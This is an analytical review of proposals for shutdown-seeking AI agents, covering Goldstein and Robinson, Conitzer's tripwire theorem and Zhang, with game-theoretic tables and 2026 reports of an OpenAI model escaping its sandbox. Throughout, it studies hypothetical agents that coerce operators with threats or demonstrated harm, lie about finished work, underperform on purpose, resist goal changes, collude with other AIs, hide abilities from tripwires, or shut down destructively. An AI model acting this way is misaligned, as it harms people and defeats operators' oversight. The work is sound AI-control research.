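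Goldstein and Robinson object that neutrality is harder to train than a plain wish for shutdown, because it requires an exact balance. The first worked example supports them, since the agent was strictly neutral at only one exact value of shutdown but pressed its own button across a wide range of values. A slight error in training would therefore be enough to remove an agent's neutrality, but not its wish for shutdown.

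This is a strong objection to any design in which training has to make two values equal. It is much weaker against Thornley's agent, because making a long life better doesn't lead that agent to prefer it to a short one. It is also weaker against Hudson's proposal, because the bonus for accepting requests doesn't need to be an exact size. Both proposals also have more experimental support than the shutdown-seeking one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists three proposals for shutdownable agents that researchers have tested experimentally, including Thornley's and Hudson's but not the shutdown-seeking one.

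Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent would resist losing its goal, and this resistance could also be strong. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 100 points and thinks it has a 95% chance of being shut down. If its operators replaced its goal with making paperclips, it would stop trying to shut down, so it might put that chance at only 40%. By its current goal, the change would lose it 55 points, and it would give up nearly that many to prevent the change.

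Thornley's agent has much the same problem. Thornley aims only to make agents that people can shut down, not ones that accept every correction. For any given lifespan, an agent that wants paperclips will make fewer if someone changes its goal halfway through, so it has a reason to object. As with a shutdown-seeking agent, people would have to shut it down before they retrained it. Of the three, only Hudson's agent has a reason to accept a new goal while it is running.

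## Whether a shutdown-seeking agent would coerce people

Thornley objects that a shutdown-seeking agent could behave badly to get its shutdown button pressed. Soares and colleagues raised the same problem in 2015 as a danger of making shutdown worth too much to an agent.

If an agent can't press its own shutdown button, it has to get its programmers to press it. They have the button so they can stop the agent if it does something undesirable. The agent therefore has a reason to do whatever undesirable thing is most likely to make them press it.

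Soares and colleagues add that an agent built with utility indifference might manage the news by committing itself to destructive acts if the news is bad. But that agent has a motive to do this only if it expects news worth managing, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent has a motive to misbehave as soon as someone turns it on.

### Ways to get the button pressed

Goldstein and Robinson discuss all such behaviour as manipulation, but it takes several forms that operators would have to deal with differently. One of their examples is an agent whose job is to produce cute pictures of animals. Suppose its operators will shut it down once it has made a thousand.

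The agent might deceive people by claiming to have made a thousand pictures when it had made only a hundred. They would lose some work but suffer no other harm, and they could check the claim by counting the pictures. The agent might instead do bad work on purpose until they gave up on it. This is harder to detect, because the agent may simply be bad at drawing.

The agent might also behave alarmingly so that people will turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that starts producing disturbing pictures for this reason, and they add that one able to hack could use that skill to annoy or scare people. In these cases, people suffer the harm before they decide whether to shut it down. If the agent instead threatens to do harm unless people shut it down, they can avoid the harm by giving in at once.

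Threats from such an agent would be unusually credible. A blackmailer often gains nothing by carrying out his threat once the victim refuses to pay, so the victim may hope he is bluffing. A shutdown-seeking agent can still get what it wants by carrying out its threat, because the harm gives its operators a new reason to shut it down. A commenter on the draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper saw no compelling reason for such an agent to stop at threats. The commenter also thought it might prefer larger harms, because they make shutdown more likely, though it might be careful to leave enough people alive to shut it down.

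### Unsafe or not useful

In that draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since it would only lead to the agent's shutdown. This is right about a false report of a thousand pictures, but not about an agent that hurts people to get their attention.

In their published paper, they take the objection more seriously and present it as a dilemma. If the agent manipulates people in harmful ways, it is unsafe. If its manipulation is harmless but keeps working, people will shut it down so often that it isn't useful. They accept that the same problem could arise with any dangerous capability the agent develops, if its environment lets it use that capability too much before it can shut down.

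Goldstein and Robinson conclude that designers can keep the design but must build the agent's surroundings carefully. They argue that a critic could make the objection decisive only by showing that no surroundings could work. They doubt this would be easy to show, though they are open to the possibility for superintelligent agents.

That is a lot to ask of a critic. A design can be a bad choice even if a perfect version of it is possible, so someone choosing between designs needs to know how likely people are to set up the agent's surroundings correctly.

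### A game with threats

A small game, with numbers invented for this report, illustrates when coercion benefits the agent. Immediate shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, shutdown after finishing its work is worth 0.8, and a slowed, delayed shutdown is worth 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, these are roughly the values of shutdown now, in 22 steps and in 160 steps.

The agent chooses between working and making a threat, which costs it nothing. If it makes a threat, the operators either give in and shut it down at once or refuse and slow it down. Let *p* be the chance that they give in. The threat pays if

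*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 > 0.8

which means that *p* must be above 0.75.

| How often operators give in | Value of a threat to the agent | Value of working | The agent's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | 0.8 | Work |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.8 | Work |
| Three times in four | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Nine times in ten | 0.92 | 0.8 | Threaten |
| Always | 1 | 0.8 | Threaten |

The argument from Soares and colleagues is a reason to expect a high *p*. People install a shutdown button so they can stop an agent that becomes dangerous. If they use it that way, they will give in to almost every serious threat. To deter threats by refusing, they would have to convince the agent that they would keep a dangerous system running, at least in a slowed state.

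A participant in the discussion of the draft didn't see why this was more of a risk with a shutdown goal than with any other goal that depends on what people do. The commenter who had raised the problem replied with an example of two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. One wants to be shut down, and the other wants $100 for a staples factory. People will try to shut down an AI that threatens them. That prospect discourages the staple-maker from making the threat, because being shut down would be a serious loss to it, but the other AI would be getting what it wants.

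The commenter added that people can trust the bargain more when the AI wants shutdown. If they pay for the factory, the staple-maker might still blow up the building or demand more money. Shutting down the AI that wants shutdown directly ends its ability to do harm. This helps people who have already been threatened, but it also makes them more willing to give in, which raises *p*.

### Slowing the agent down

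Goldstein and Robinson's main suggestion is to answer misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown". Operators would cut the agent's computing power until it had almost shut down, leaving it too little to go on manipulating people or to speed up its own end. The agent might then judge that doing its work was the better way to reach its goal. (In their draft they had suggested two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown and one for a "sad" shutdown that operators could use as a threat.)

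Slow shutdown is the outcome worth 0.2 in the game. How well slow shutdown deters threats depends heavily on how long the work takes. If finishing the work is worth *w* and a slow shutdown is worth *s*, the agent does better by making a threat when *p* is above (*w* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). The table gives this threshold for jobs of different lengths, again with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Length of the job | Value of working | Threshold if slow shutdown takes 160 steps | Threshold if the agent stays slowed forever |
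|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 94% | 95% |
| 22 steps | 0.8 | 75% | 80% |
| 69 steps | 0.5 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 120 steps | 0.3 | 12.5% | 30% |

For a five-step job, the agent will work unless it is almost sure that the operators would give in to a threat. For a 120-step job, a one-in-eight chance that they would give in is enough to make a threat worthwhile. For a 200-step job, working would be worth only about 0.13, so the agent would do better to misbehave even if the operators never gave in. A slow shutdown has to last longer than the job to discourage threats, and even keeping the agent slowed forever only modestly raises the chance at which a threat becomes worthwhile.

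This supports another of the commenter's points. Provoking people might not be a major problem with small, easy tasks. But for most of what people would want a very capable AI to do, such as automating AI safety research, failing catastrophically would be far easier than doing the job.

Slow shutdown works better against deception than against threats. Suppose the agent can lie about finishing its work, and the operators shut it down immediately if they believe it and slowly if they catch it. With the 22-step job, catching more than one lie in four makes lying a bad choice, but with the 120-step job they would have to catch seven in eight. Operators can also safely punish a lie they discover. They can deter deliberately bad work in the same way by slowing the agent after any bad work, without having to determine whether it was trying. But an agent that can't do the job well can then expect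 only 0.2 however hard it tries, so a threat becomes the better choice if there is any chance the operators would give in.

Punishing a threat is riskier for the operators. Suppose they would lose 100 points if the agent carried out its threat, immediate shutdown would certainly prevent that, and a slow shutdown would leave a 2% chance of it. Slowing the agent would then mean an expected loss of 2 points, while giving in would mean none. A company that runs many such agents might accept that loss to discourage later threats, but someone facing a single agent and a serious threat probably wouldn't. The agent could also arrange the harm in advance so that slowing it wouldn't help, for example by leaving a program on someone else's server that deletes files unless the agent shuts down on time.

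Slowing the agent also poses a practical difficulty. If shutdown means computing use below some threshold, operators would have to find a level of computing use above that threshold, so that the agent does not get what it wants, but too low for it to scheme.

Soares and colleagues object to building an agent that wants to manipulate people and then penalising it when it does. They argue that a penalty for deception only gives the agent a reason to look for unusual ways of influencing people that its designers forgot to penalise. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They consider it a mistake to build an agent that searches for ways to manipulate people, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

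This objection applies to slow shutdown. In the game, the agent needs only one method that it thinks has more than a 75% chance of bringing immediate shutdown. If it can think of twenty methods, each with an independent 5% chance of being that good, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Even if operators respond well to every method they have foreseen, the agent might keep searching until it finds one they haven't.

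### Trying again after a failure

Goldstein and Robinson don't expect designers to foresee everything, and they think the main benefit of a shutdown goal is that it lets people fail safely and try again. If the agent produces disturbing pictures and people shut it down, they can change its surroundings or design so that the next version gains less from disturbing pictures than from cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson add that people could use shutdown-seeking agents that have already passed safety checks to help design the surroundings for new ones.

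The agent that misbehaves still gets its immediate shutdown, so the plan doesn't deter it. Any benefit comes from what the designers learn, which is worth the damage if the agent produces disturbing pictures but not if it destroys a building. Designers also learn only from failures they notice. If a version gets its shutdown by lying and nobody finds out, they may think it did its job and use the same design again.

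In the discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, someone asked whether the agent would bully its operators into shutting it down right away. Another participant thought this would be a fairly benign failure in itself. But they expected that people might keep trying until the agent failed in a different way, or that the first attempt might end in catastrophe.

Conitzer fears a race in which developers, to get the work they want, repeatedly turn an agent back on as soon as it shuts itself down and make shutdown a little harder each time. This would defeat the purpose of the safeguard, though continuing might make sense if they first studied what had happened and learned something reassuring. Each round would also leave the agent with fewer ways to shut down without involving people, which would make coercion more attractive.

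Zhang replied that the agent could bully people only if it understood its situation, which is one of the things the design tries to detect. The hope is that an agent with that much understanding would find a way to shut itself down first. Conitzer similarly says that if an agent can manipulate people but can't reach its button, its designers have made the barrier too strong.

Giving the agent easy access to immediate shutdown is a better answer than punishment, because the agent then gains nothing from a threat. An agent that can frighten people but can't yet reach the shutdown button is still a danger. Frightening people may not take much skill, since an agent that can send messages can make a threat, and operators who can't tell whether it is serious may give in.

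### Using the agents only in development

Shutdown-seeking agents that often stop before finishing their work would be expensive to use. Goldstein and Robinson call this a "safety tax", meaning the benefits people give up to make AI safer. If the tax is high, some firms will have a reason to build more dangerous systems instead.

To avoid the tax, they suggest building shutdown-seeking agents first and using them to test the development process. Once developers had checked the process thoroughly, they would use it to make and release agents with other goals, such as producing paperclips. The released agents would have no reason to manipulate their users into turning them off.

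Developers would lose less by giving in to the agent's threats before deployment than after it. Nobody would depend on the agent's work yet, and the developers could limit its contact with the outside world. If it threatened them, they could shut it down and lose only a test.

The disadvantage is that the released agents wouldn't have the shutdown goal, so, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, it would no longer reveal when one of them had become dangerous. Testing agents that welcome shutdown also wouldn't show developers whether a paperclip-making agent would resist it, which is the problem the shutdown goal was supposed to solve. Developers might still find faults that affect both kinds of agent, such as a training method that tends to produce the wrong goal.

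### Giving in at once

The participant who saw no special risk in a shutdown goal recommended that people commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI immediately if it makes any plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but the participant thought the policy would push them to keep improving their designs. Goldstein and Robinson's reviewer made a similar suggestion about an agent that attempts a takeover.

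Once the agent has made a threat, giving in is probably the right response, because it stops the agent quickly and the agent has no reason to resist. But if the agent knows that people will always give in, *p* is 1. A threat is then worth 1 to the agent, compared with 0.8 for working, so the agent always threatens and never does the job.

Giving in only to plausible threats would be worse in one respect, because the agent would have to make its threats plausible. Suppose operators give in to 30% of vague threats and 95% of threats that come with a demonstration, such as a small cyberattack. A vague threat is worth 0.44 to the agent, less than it would get from working, while a threat with a demonstration is worth 0.96. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire the ability to do harm and to cause some harm as proof.

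Operators could avoid this by shutting down any agent that asks. The agent would then have no need to threaten anyone, but it would ask immediately, which would make it safe but useless. This is the other side of Goldstein and Robinson's dilemma.

A delay could in principle allow both safety and work. If the operators shut down every agent that asked or threatened, but always kept it slowed for 23 steps first, the agent would do slightly better to finish its 22-step job. The delay can be much shorter than 160 steps because the operators never shut an agent down early. This works only if the slowed agent can do no harm during the delay, since otherwise the operators would have a reason to end it early.

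### Whether the operators are making the threat

The design can itself look like coercion, because people create an agent that wants to stop and then keep it running until it does what they ask. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* notes that this could backfire if the agent has a policy of not giving in to threats.

A commenter there argued that an agent that would rather not exist might refuse to work, even after someone has built it, because it wants to be the kind of agent that nobody builds. Developers build the agent because they expect it to work in exchange for shutdown, so they would have less reason to build one that would refuse. The commenter thought that even smart humans could reason this out, so a slightly superhuman AI should be able to as well.

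Whether this reasoning applies depends on what the agent wants. The earlier agent that receives −1 at every step would be better off never existing, which is worth 0, than completing a five-step job, which is worth about −4.1. An agent that gains a point when it shuts down must exist to gain anything, so it doesn't have this reason to refuse. The reasoning also requires the developers to predict fairly accurately whether the agent would cooperate.

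Zhang answered that if the agent refuses the bargain and shuts itself down, the safeguard has worked, although people still don't have the work they wanted. Zhang also suggested that designers could make the agent want to do the task for its own sake but want shutdown more, and perhaps make it value having been created. Zhang admitted that the agent might instead kill people or build other agents that would, which would be a failure of the design, but wasn't convinced that this was likely.

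The commenter replied that each of these additions requires more control over the agent's goals. Developers who could make an agent want exactly this combination could probably also make it want to do the task safely, and then they wouldn't need the shutdown goal. This is a serious problem for the more elaborate versions of the proposal, since supporters recommend the proposal partly because shutdown is supposed to be a simple goal.

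Another participant in that discussion objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist. Zhang accepted that such an agent might suffer if it were conscious, but suspected that this intuition comes mostly from an analogy with suicidal people. If the agent could suffer, slow shutdown would be especially troubling because it works by prolonging a condition the agent wants to end.

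### Harm without a threat

An agent can also hurt people without trying to influence them, if it chooses a destructive method of shutdown because that method is quick or reliable. One of the more exotic suggestions in the discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* is that the agent might infect its operators with a "death-cult meme", a set of beliefs that leads them to destroy it. Nothing would then stop those beliefs from spreading to everyone else.

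If the agent wants to stay off, people who could restart it are an obstacle. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft suggested that the agent might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to switch it on, repair it or supply it with power. Deleting its own files would be far less destructive, but the agent could never be sure that nobody had kept a backup.

Copies create a similar problem. Suppose an agent regards every copy of itself as part of itself and gains nothing unless they all stop. If it has a 99% chance of shutting down each copy, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of stopping all of them when there are ten. With a thousand copies, that chance falls to about 0.004%. The agent would then do much better with a method that had even a 1% chance of stopping every copy at once, such as destroying the power grid. Wider use of such a system means more copies,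 which gives the agent a stronger reason to prefer an indiscriminate method.

A commenter on the *Meeseeks* proposal argued that the agent will blow up the world before shutting down, to make sure it never runs again, unless it cares only about ending its present experience. That claim is too strong, because an agent could want permanent shutdown and still be impatient enough to accept some risk of a restart. Zhang replied that the agent is supposed to be very short-sighted and that developers would increase its abilities gradually, so it should be able to shut itself down instantly long before it could do anything that extreme.

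Conitzer suggests that if an agent wants only to press the button and is still running afterwards, it might press the button many times or acquire large amounts of resources to make sure it had really pressed it.

Shutdown could be harmful even when the agent does it exactly as intended. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that fails to reach its shutdown button for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finally succeeds. People could go back to an older, less capable version, but if the AI succeeded because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older version might be able to shut itself down too.

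### Helping other AIs to shut down

Conitzer also suggests that an agent might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs get shut down, even if it doesn't care about them. Whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers what its actions would be evidence of as well as what they would cause, and helping AIs that think as it does is evidence that they will help it too. Causal decision theory ignores this evidence because it considers only what the agent's actions would cause.

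Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of shutting down if it acts alone. Helping others would lower its score by 0.02, on a scale where shutdown is worth 1, but would be evidence that its own chance of shutdown is 95%. An agent that follows evidential decision theory values helping at 0.93 and acting alone at 0.90, so it helps. An agent that follows causal decision theory values helping at 0.88, because its help doesn't cause the others to do anything for it, so it acts alone.

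Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what similar agents will choose. Conitzer notes that this theory may also recommend helping other agents get shut down. That could mean breaking into another company's systems or frightening people into turning off every AI they run.

Conitzer suggests that it might be enough to make the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs". Help from other AIs would then be useless to the agent, so it would have no reason to offer any in return. But this goal could also give the agent a new reason to defend itself, because it would fail if another AI shut it down first.

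He admits this may seem fanciful and doesn't expect it from today's AI, but he adds that people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a more advanced system's thinking is. If he is right, this is a problem for Goldstein and Robinson's plan to have shutdown-seeking agents help design the surroundings for new ones, because an agent that reasons this way might deliberately leave the new agent an easy way to get shut down.

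## Whether the agent would stop before it became dangerous

An agent that can shut itself down at any time has no reason to threaten anyone, but it also does no work. The unfriendly environment is therefore meant to keep the off switch out of the agent's reach until the agent starts to become dangerous. This makes the switch a tripwire, a mechanism that automatically stops an agent once it shows a specified capability.

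Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage of their proposal may be that an agent would shut itself down before it became dangerous. They have in mind deployed agents that developers would otherwise have to spend resources monitoring. In one of their examples, developers worry that an agent will learn to use the internet, so they put the instructions for shutting down on a website. In another, developers order the agent not to shut down, so it can shut down only by learning to disobey.

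An ordinary tripwire has to work even if the agent is trying to avoid it. Conitzer points out that developers may not know what to look for, especially if the agent hides its abilities. An agent that wants to shut down has a reason to set off the tripwire as soon as it can.

### A weak barrier inside a strong one

In Conitzer's design, the agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work. Two barriers surround the agent. The inner one is deliberately weak, only strong enough that developers should start to worry about any agent that gets through it. Just beyond it is a simple, fast and reliable off switch. The outer barrier separates the agent and the switch from the rest of the world, and developers make it as strong as they can.

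To be useful, the agent needs some contact with people, such as text messages. It might use this contact to manipulate someone instead of breaking through either barrier. Conitzer therefore wants the inner barrier to have several exits, one for each ability that worries the developers. For manipulation, he suggests puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone. For internet access, he suggests a public website that lets the agent out, or shuts it down, when anyone visits. The website might cover manipulation too, since an agent that could manipulate people could probably get someone to visit it.

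Zhang also proposed several tripwires for different dangers. An agent meant to think about only one subject could have an easy exit puzzle just outside it. Another puzzle could be visible only to an agent that understands its own situation.

### The theorem and its proof

Conitzer describes an agent by a list of its capability levels. If hacking and persuasion are the only capabilities that matter, an agent at (3, 0) has a hacking level of 3 and no ability to persuade. One list is lower than another if every number in it is lower.

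His informal theorem is that developers will never create a dangerous agent if, for every dangerous list *c*, there is a lower list *a* such that:

- an agent at *a*, or anywhere above it, can get through the inner barrier;
- developers will try out an agent at some level *b* between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
- the agent at *b* will immediately go through the barrier and press the button;
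- developers will then immediately stop creating stronger agents.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose developers create a dangerous agent at *c*. They must already have tried a weaker agent at *b*, which could get through the inner barrier. That agent went through at once and shut itself down, and the developers stopped creating stronger agents. Since *c* is stronger than *b*, they never created the agent at *c*, which contradicts the assumption.

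Suppose an agent is dangerous at hacking level 5 and persuasion level 1, written (5, 1), and also at (1, 4) and anywhere above either point. An exit that opens at (3, 0) comes before the danger at (5, 1) because both levels are lower. An agent at (4, 0.5) could therefore leave before any agent reached that danger. But an agent at (1, 4) couldn't open this exit because its hacking level is too low. Developers also need an exit that opens through persuasion, for example at (0, 3), and need to test an agent between that exit and the danger at (1, 4), such as one at (0.5, 3.5).

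The table shows what happens if developers build agents in three different orders, assuming that every agent able to leave does so and that developers stop when one shuts itself down.

| Agents, in order | With only the hacking exit | With both exits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3), (6, 5) | (4, 3) shuts down, before any danger | (4, 3) shuts down, before any danger |
| (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5) | No agent can leave, and (2, 5) is dangerous | (1, 3) shuts down, before any danger |
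| (2, 2), (6, 2) | (6, 2) can leave, but is already dangerous | (6, 2) can leave, but is already dangerous |

In the first row, the hacking exit also protects people from the danger of persuasion, but only because the agent's hacking ability happened to improve early enough. Conitzer mentions this kind of luck, where developers may overlook one danger and still be safe if a different ability triggers a shutdown first and they change course.

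The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will be useful. An exit that every agent could open would satisfy the theorem's first condition, but none of the agents would do any work. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says he states them to show how hard it would be to make a foolproof arrangement.

### An exit below every danger

To satisfy the first condition, developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and find a harmless test that an agent will pass before it can do harm. Zhang worries that no suitable tests exist. Any test might be so easy that every useful agent passes it, or so hard that only an agent already out of control can. For example, suppose an agent needs a hacking level of 4 to find security flaws and becomes dangerous at 5. If the exit opens at 3, the agent leaves before it does any work, so the exit has to open between 4 and 5.

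Zhang would rather make it too easy for an agent to shut itself down than too hard. Goldstein and Robinson want an agent to need much greater abilities than it has to shut down without first doing its work. Developers can follow both pieces of advice only if the abilities an agent needs to be useful fall well short of those that would make it dangerous.

An incident at OpenAI shows how an agent could gain an ability without being able to use the exit meant to detect it. In September 2026, one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody had given the model a shutdown goal, but even if it had wanted to shut down, a website exit would have worked only if the model could reach that site.

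The exits must also be easier to find than any way through the outer barrier. Developers can't confirm this if they don't know the outer barrier's weaknesses. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

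### Whether capabilities grow in small steps

The second condition fails if developers go straight from an agent that can't open an exit to one that is already dangerous, as in the last row of the table. That agent might still choose to shut down, but people would be relying on its goal with no earlier warning.

Published scores give only weak evidence about the size of these steps. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says its Mythos 5.2 model found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than the earlier Opus 5.5 in an internal test. That looks like a modest step, but it is the company's own figure, and a small rise in an average score could hide an important new ability.

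Released models also don't include every step. OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the news outlet Axios that their next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but are harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The theorem requires developers to finish evaluating each of these models before they try a stronger one, so testing before public release isn't enough if a company has already used the model to build its successor.

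Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This helps with part of this problem if two weeks is long enough to discover what the new model can do.

An agent's abilities can also jump without any training. The configuration error at OpenAI gave a model internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Similarly, giving an agent a new tool may take it past the point where it would have stopped and make it dangerous in a single step, so the tests would have to cover changes to an agent's surroundings as well as new models.

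### Whether the agent stops at once

Even an agent that wants to shut down may put it off. Conitzer gives the example of a language model that has already learned to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down quickly, and to do some work if that isn't possible, the model might do the work first and make major changes to the world along the way.

The same thing could happen if the agent adds its two goals together. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent can first finish a five-step job worth 10 points, doing both is worth about 105, so it delays shutdown. It shuts down at once only if the job is worth less than about 5 points. Under Conitzer's wording, the work counts only if the agent fails to shut down, which avoids this problem if the agent understands the wording that way.

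Zhang, like Goldstein and Robinson, also considers whether the exits encourage an agent to develop the abilities that people fear. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that this would make much difference, because those abilities are useful for most goals, and they think a shutdown-seeking agent would use them only to shut down. In the draft of their paper, they suggested the goal "shut down if you can", which an agent also achieves by never developing the dangerous ability. This goal removes the agent's reason to develop the ability, but also its reason to work, since an agent without the ability has already achieved its goal. The agent would need a second goal to make it work, as in Conitzer's design.

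A more serious problem is that an agent that never acquired the shutdown goal could recognise the tripwire and avoid it. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their agent can open an exit and, independently, a 90% chance that it wants to shut down. If it doesn't shut down, the chance that it can open an exit falls to about 9%. But in all of those cases, the agent can get out and doesn't want to shut down. An untriggered tripwire should therefore reassure developers only as far as they trust that the agent wants to shut down.

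### Whether developers would stop

The last condition depends on people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

After its September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences and cut off the models' internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It also decided not to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of its task. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

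These events show that a leading developer will interrupt its work even at some loss to itself. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop creating stronger systems, as the theorem requires. A shutdown-seeking agent might also cause less alarm than a model that escapes, because it would turn itself off and leave no damage.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei says no incident prompted this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international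 slowdown.

Their disagreement matters for Conitzer's theorem because its conclusion covers every developer. If one company stops after a shutdown and a rival builds the stronger system, people still face the danger. Laws could make stopping depend less on each company's choice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed legislation would let regulators block the training or internal use of models they considered too risky.

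### Time spent looking for an exit

An agent might soon give up looking for an exit, as Conitzer expects. Suppose, for example, that the agent values shutting down 100 points more than carrying on, and that each step it spends searching loses it 1 point of work. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it can open an exit. If it can, each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

The first attempt is worth 5 points, so the agent makes it. Each failure makes the agent less confident that it can open an exit, so the next three attempts are worth about 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The fourth is worth too little to make, so the agent stops after three. Even if shutting down were worth 10,000 points more than carrying on, it would stop after ten attempts.

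Whether the agent would stop depends on the kind of puzzle. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success no matter how many have failed, each is worth 1.5 points and the agent never stops trying. It also never stops if it ranks shutdown strictly above work, because even the smallest chance of shutdown then outweighs any amount of work. Designers who want useful work have to build an agent that would give up a very small chance of shutdown for enough work.

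Conitzer adds that companies will have a strong commercial reason to build agents that make such decisions well, especially if users rely on them for tasks like making purchases. He concedes that a company might still leave out the shutdown goal to avoid losing even a short search.

### Depending on an agent that later stops

A puzzle that rewards persistence also makes an agent more likely to shut down after people have come to depend on it. If an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a way to shut down, it has a 97% chance of completing a month's trial, but a 67% chance of shutting down within its first three years.

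Conitzer therefore recommends exits of the "either you get it right away or you never will" variety. An agent that fails in its first hour should then be unlikely to succeed years later. This would reduce wasted effort and the risk of a sudden loss, but it wouldn't help if a new discovery made the puzzle easier. Copies of the agent in many businesses might then all shut down at about the same time, so operators would need a fallback that didn't depend on the same puzzle.

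### Restarting behind a stronger barrier

Conitzer fears that after a shutdown, developers may be tempted to restart the agent behind a stronger inner barrier. Zhang expects some shutdowns to be unnecessary and says that people can always turn the agent back on, but that they should think hard before restarting one that has set off a tripwire.

Developers may mistake a harmless shutdown for evidence that the agent's abilities were harmless. Suppose they know only that hacking ability becomes dangerous at some level between 3 and 8, with every level in that range equally likely. Letting the agent shut itself down at level 3 is safe. If they raise the required level to 4, there is a 20% chance that an agent could become dangerous before it could shut itself down, and at 5 the chance is 40%. A previous harmless shutdown doesn't lower these chances, because that agent used its ability only to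 turn itself off.

Strengthening the outer barrier doesn't have this drawback. OpenAI's repairs after September did only this, since its models had no exit that the company wanted them to find. In Conitzer's design, developers would have to keep the two kinds of repair separate, and they would be under commercial pressure to treat every shutdown as a fault.

Conitzer expects that even developers who study each shutdown and deal with its cause will eventually encounter a dangerous ability they didn't anticipate. He notes that other safety methods have the same problem if they rely on shutting down an AI when something looks wrong.

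A commenter on Zhang's proposal suggested using the shutdown goal only as a fire alarm. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable agents that wanted nothing except to shut down. If one succeeded, they would know not to build anything more capable until they could make it safe. Zhang thought this was better than the original proposal and needed fewer assumptions. Developers would no longer be tempted to restart an agent for the sake of its work, though they could still be tempted to ignore the alarm.

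### Adding the shutdown goal to other safeguards

Conitzer doesn't want developers to rely on the shutdown goal alone. They could use every other available method to make the agent's secondary goal safe, then add the shutdown goal in case those methods fail. He asks whether anyone could prove that adding it never makes people less safe. This would be a more modest result than his theorem, because developers wouldn't have to anticipate every danger.

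He doesn't offer a proof, and he thinks the claim needs further assumptions, because an AI more powerful than its developers intended might benefit people, who would then be worse off if it shut down. Coercion is a more worrying exception, because an agent with a harmless secondary goal may have no reason to frighten anyone until its designers also make it want to be shut down.

Conitzer thinks a properly developed version may be "one tool among others" for preventing uncontrolled AI. He warns that it shouldn't give people false confidence that they can safely move fast, or take effort away from other safety work. Even if it worked, people would still have to decide who should control the AI and how to use it.

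## Whether the agent's influence ends when it does

An agent that stops on time can leave things behind, such as programs that keep running, bargains with other agents, or notes for the next agent. davidad's agent, which loses 1,000 points if it is still on at step 100, places no value on anything that happens later, so it has no reason to want influence over the later world for its own sake. But it may want that influence if it helps the agent earn points before the deadline or avoid the penalty.

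### An uncertain clock

One commenter objected to davidad that an agent with any doubt about the time will keep acting past its deadline in case its clock is wrong. Goldstein and Robinson similarly think that a goal with a date, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, but not if the agent is unsure of the date.

The objection is strong against an agent that has only a time-bounded objective, with no penalty for staying on. Suppose its clock reads 105, past its deadline, but it thinks there is a 1% chance that the clock is fast and 20 steps remain, each worth 1 point. Nothing the agent does after the deadline matters to it, so only the 1% case affects its choice. If someone tries to turn it off, it can block the attempt by giving up 5 points of work. Blocking saves an expected 0.2 points and loses an expected 0.05, so the agent resists,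 just as it would if it were sure that 20 steps remained. A smaller chance reduces both numbers by the same factor, so it would resist even if the chance were one in a million.

davidad's penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose the clock may be up to ten steps fast or slow, with every error equally likely. When it reads 90, there is about a 5% chance that the real time is already 100. Another step of work would gain the agent 1 point and risk an expected penalty of about 48, so it shuts down early. On average it loses ten steps of work, and it would give up nearly 10 points for an exact clock. An agent with no idea which of the 100 steps came next would shut down at once, which is safe but useless.

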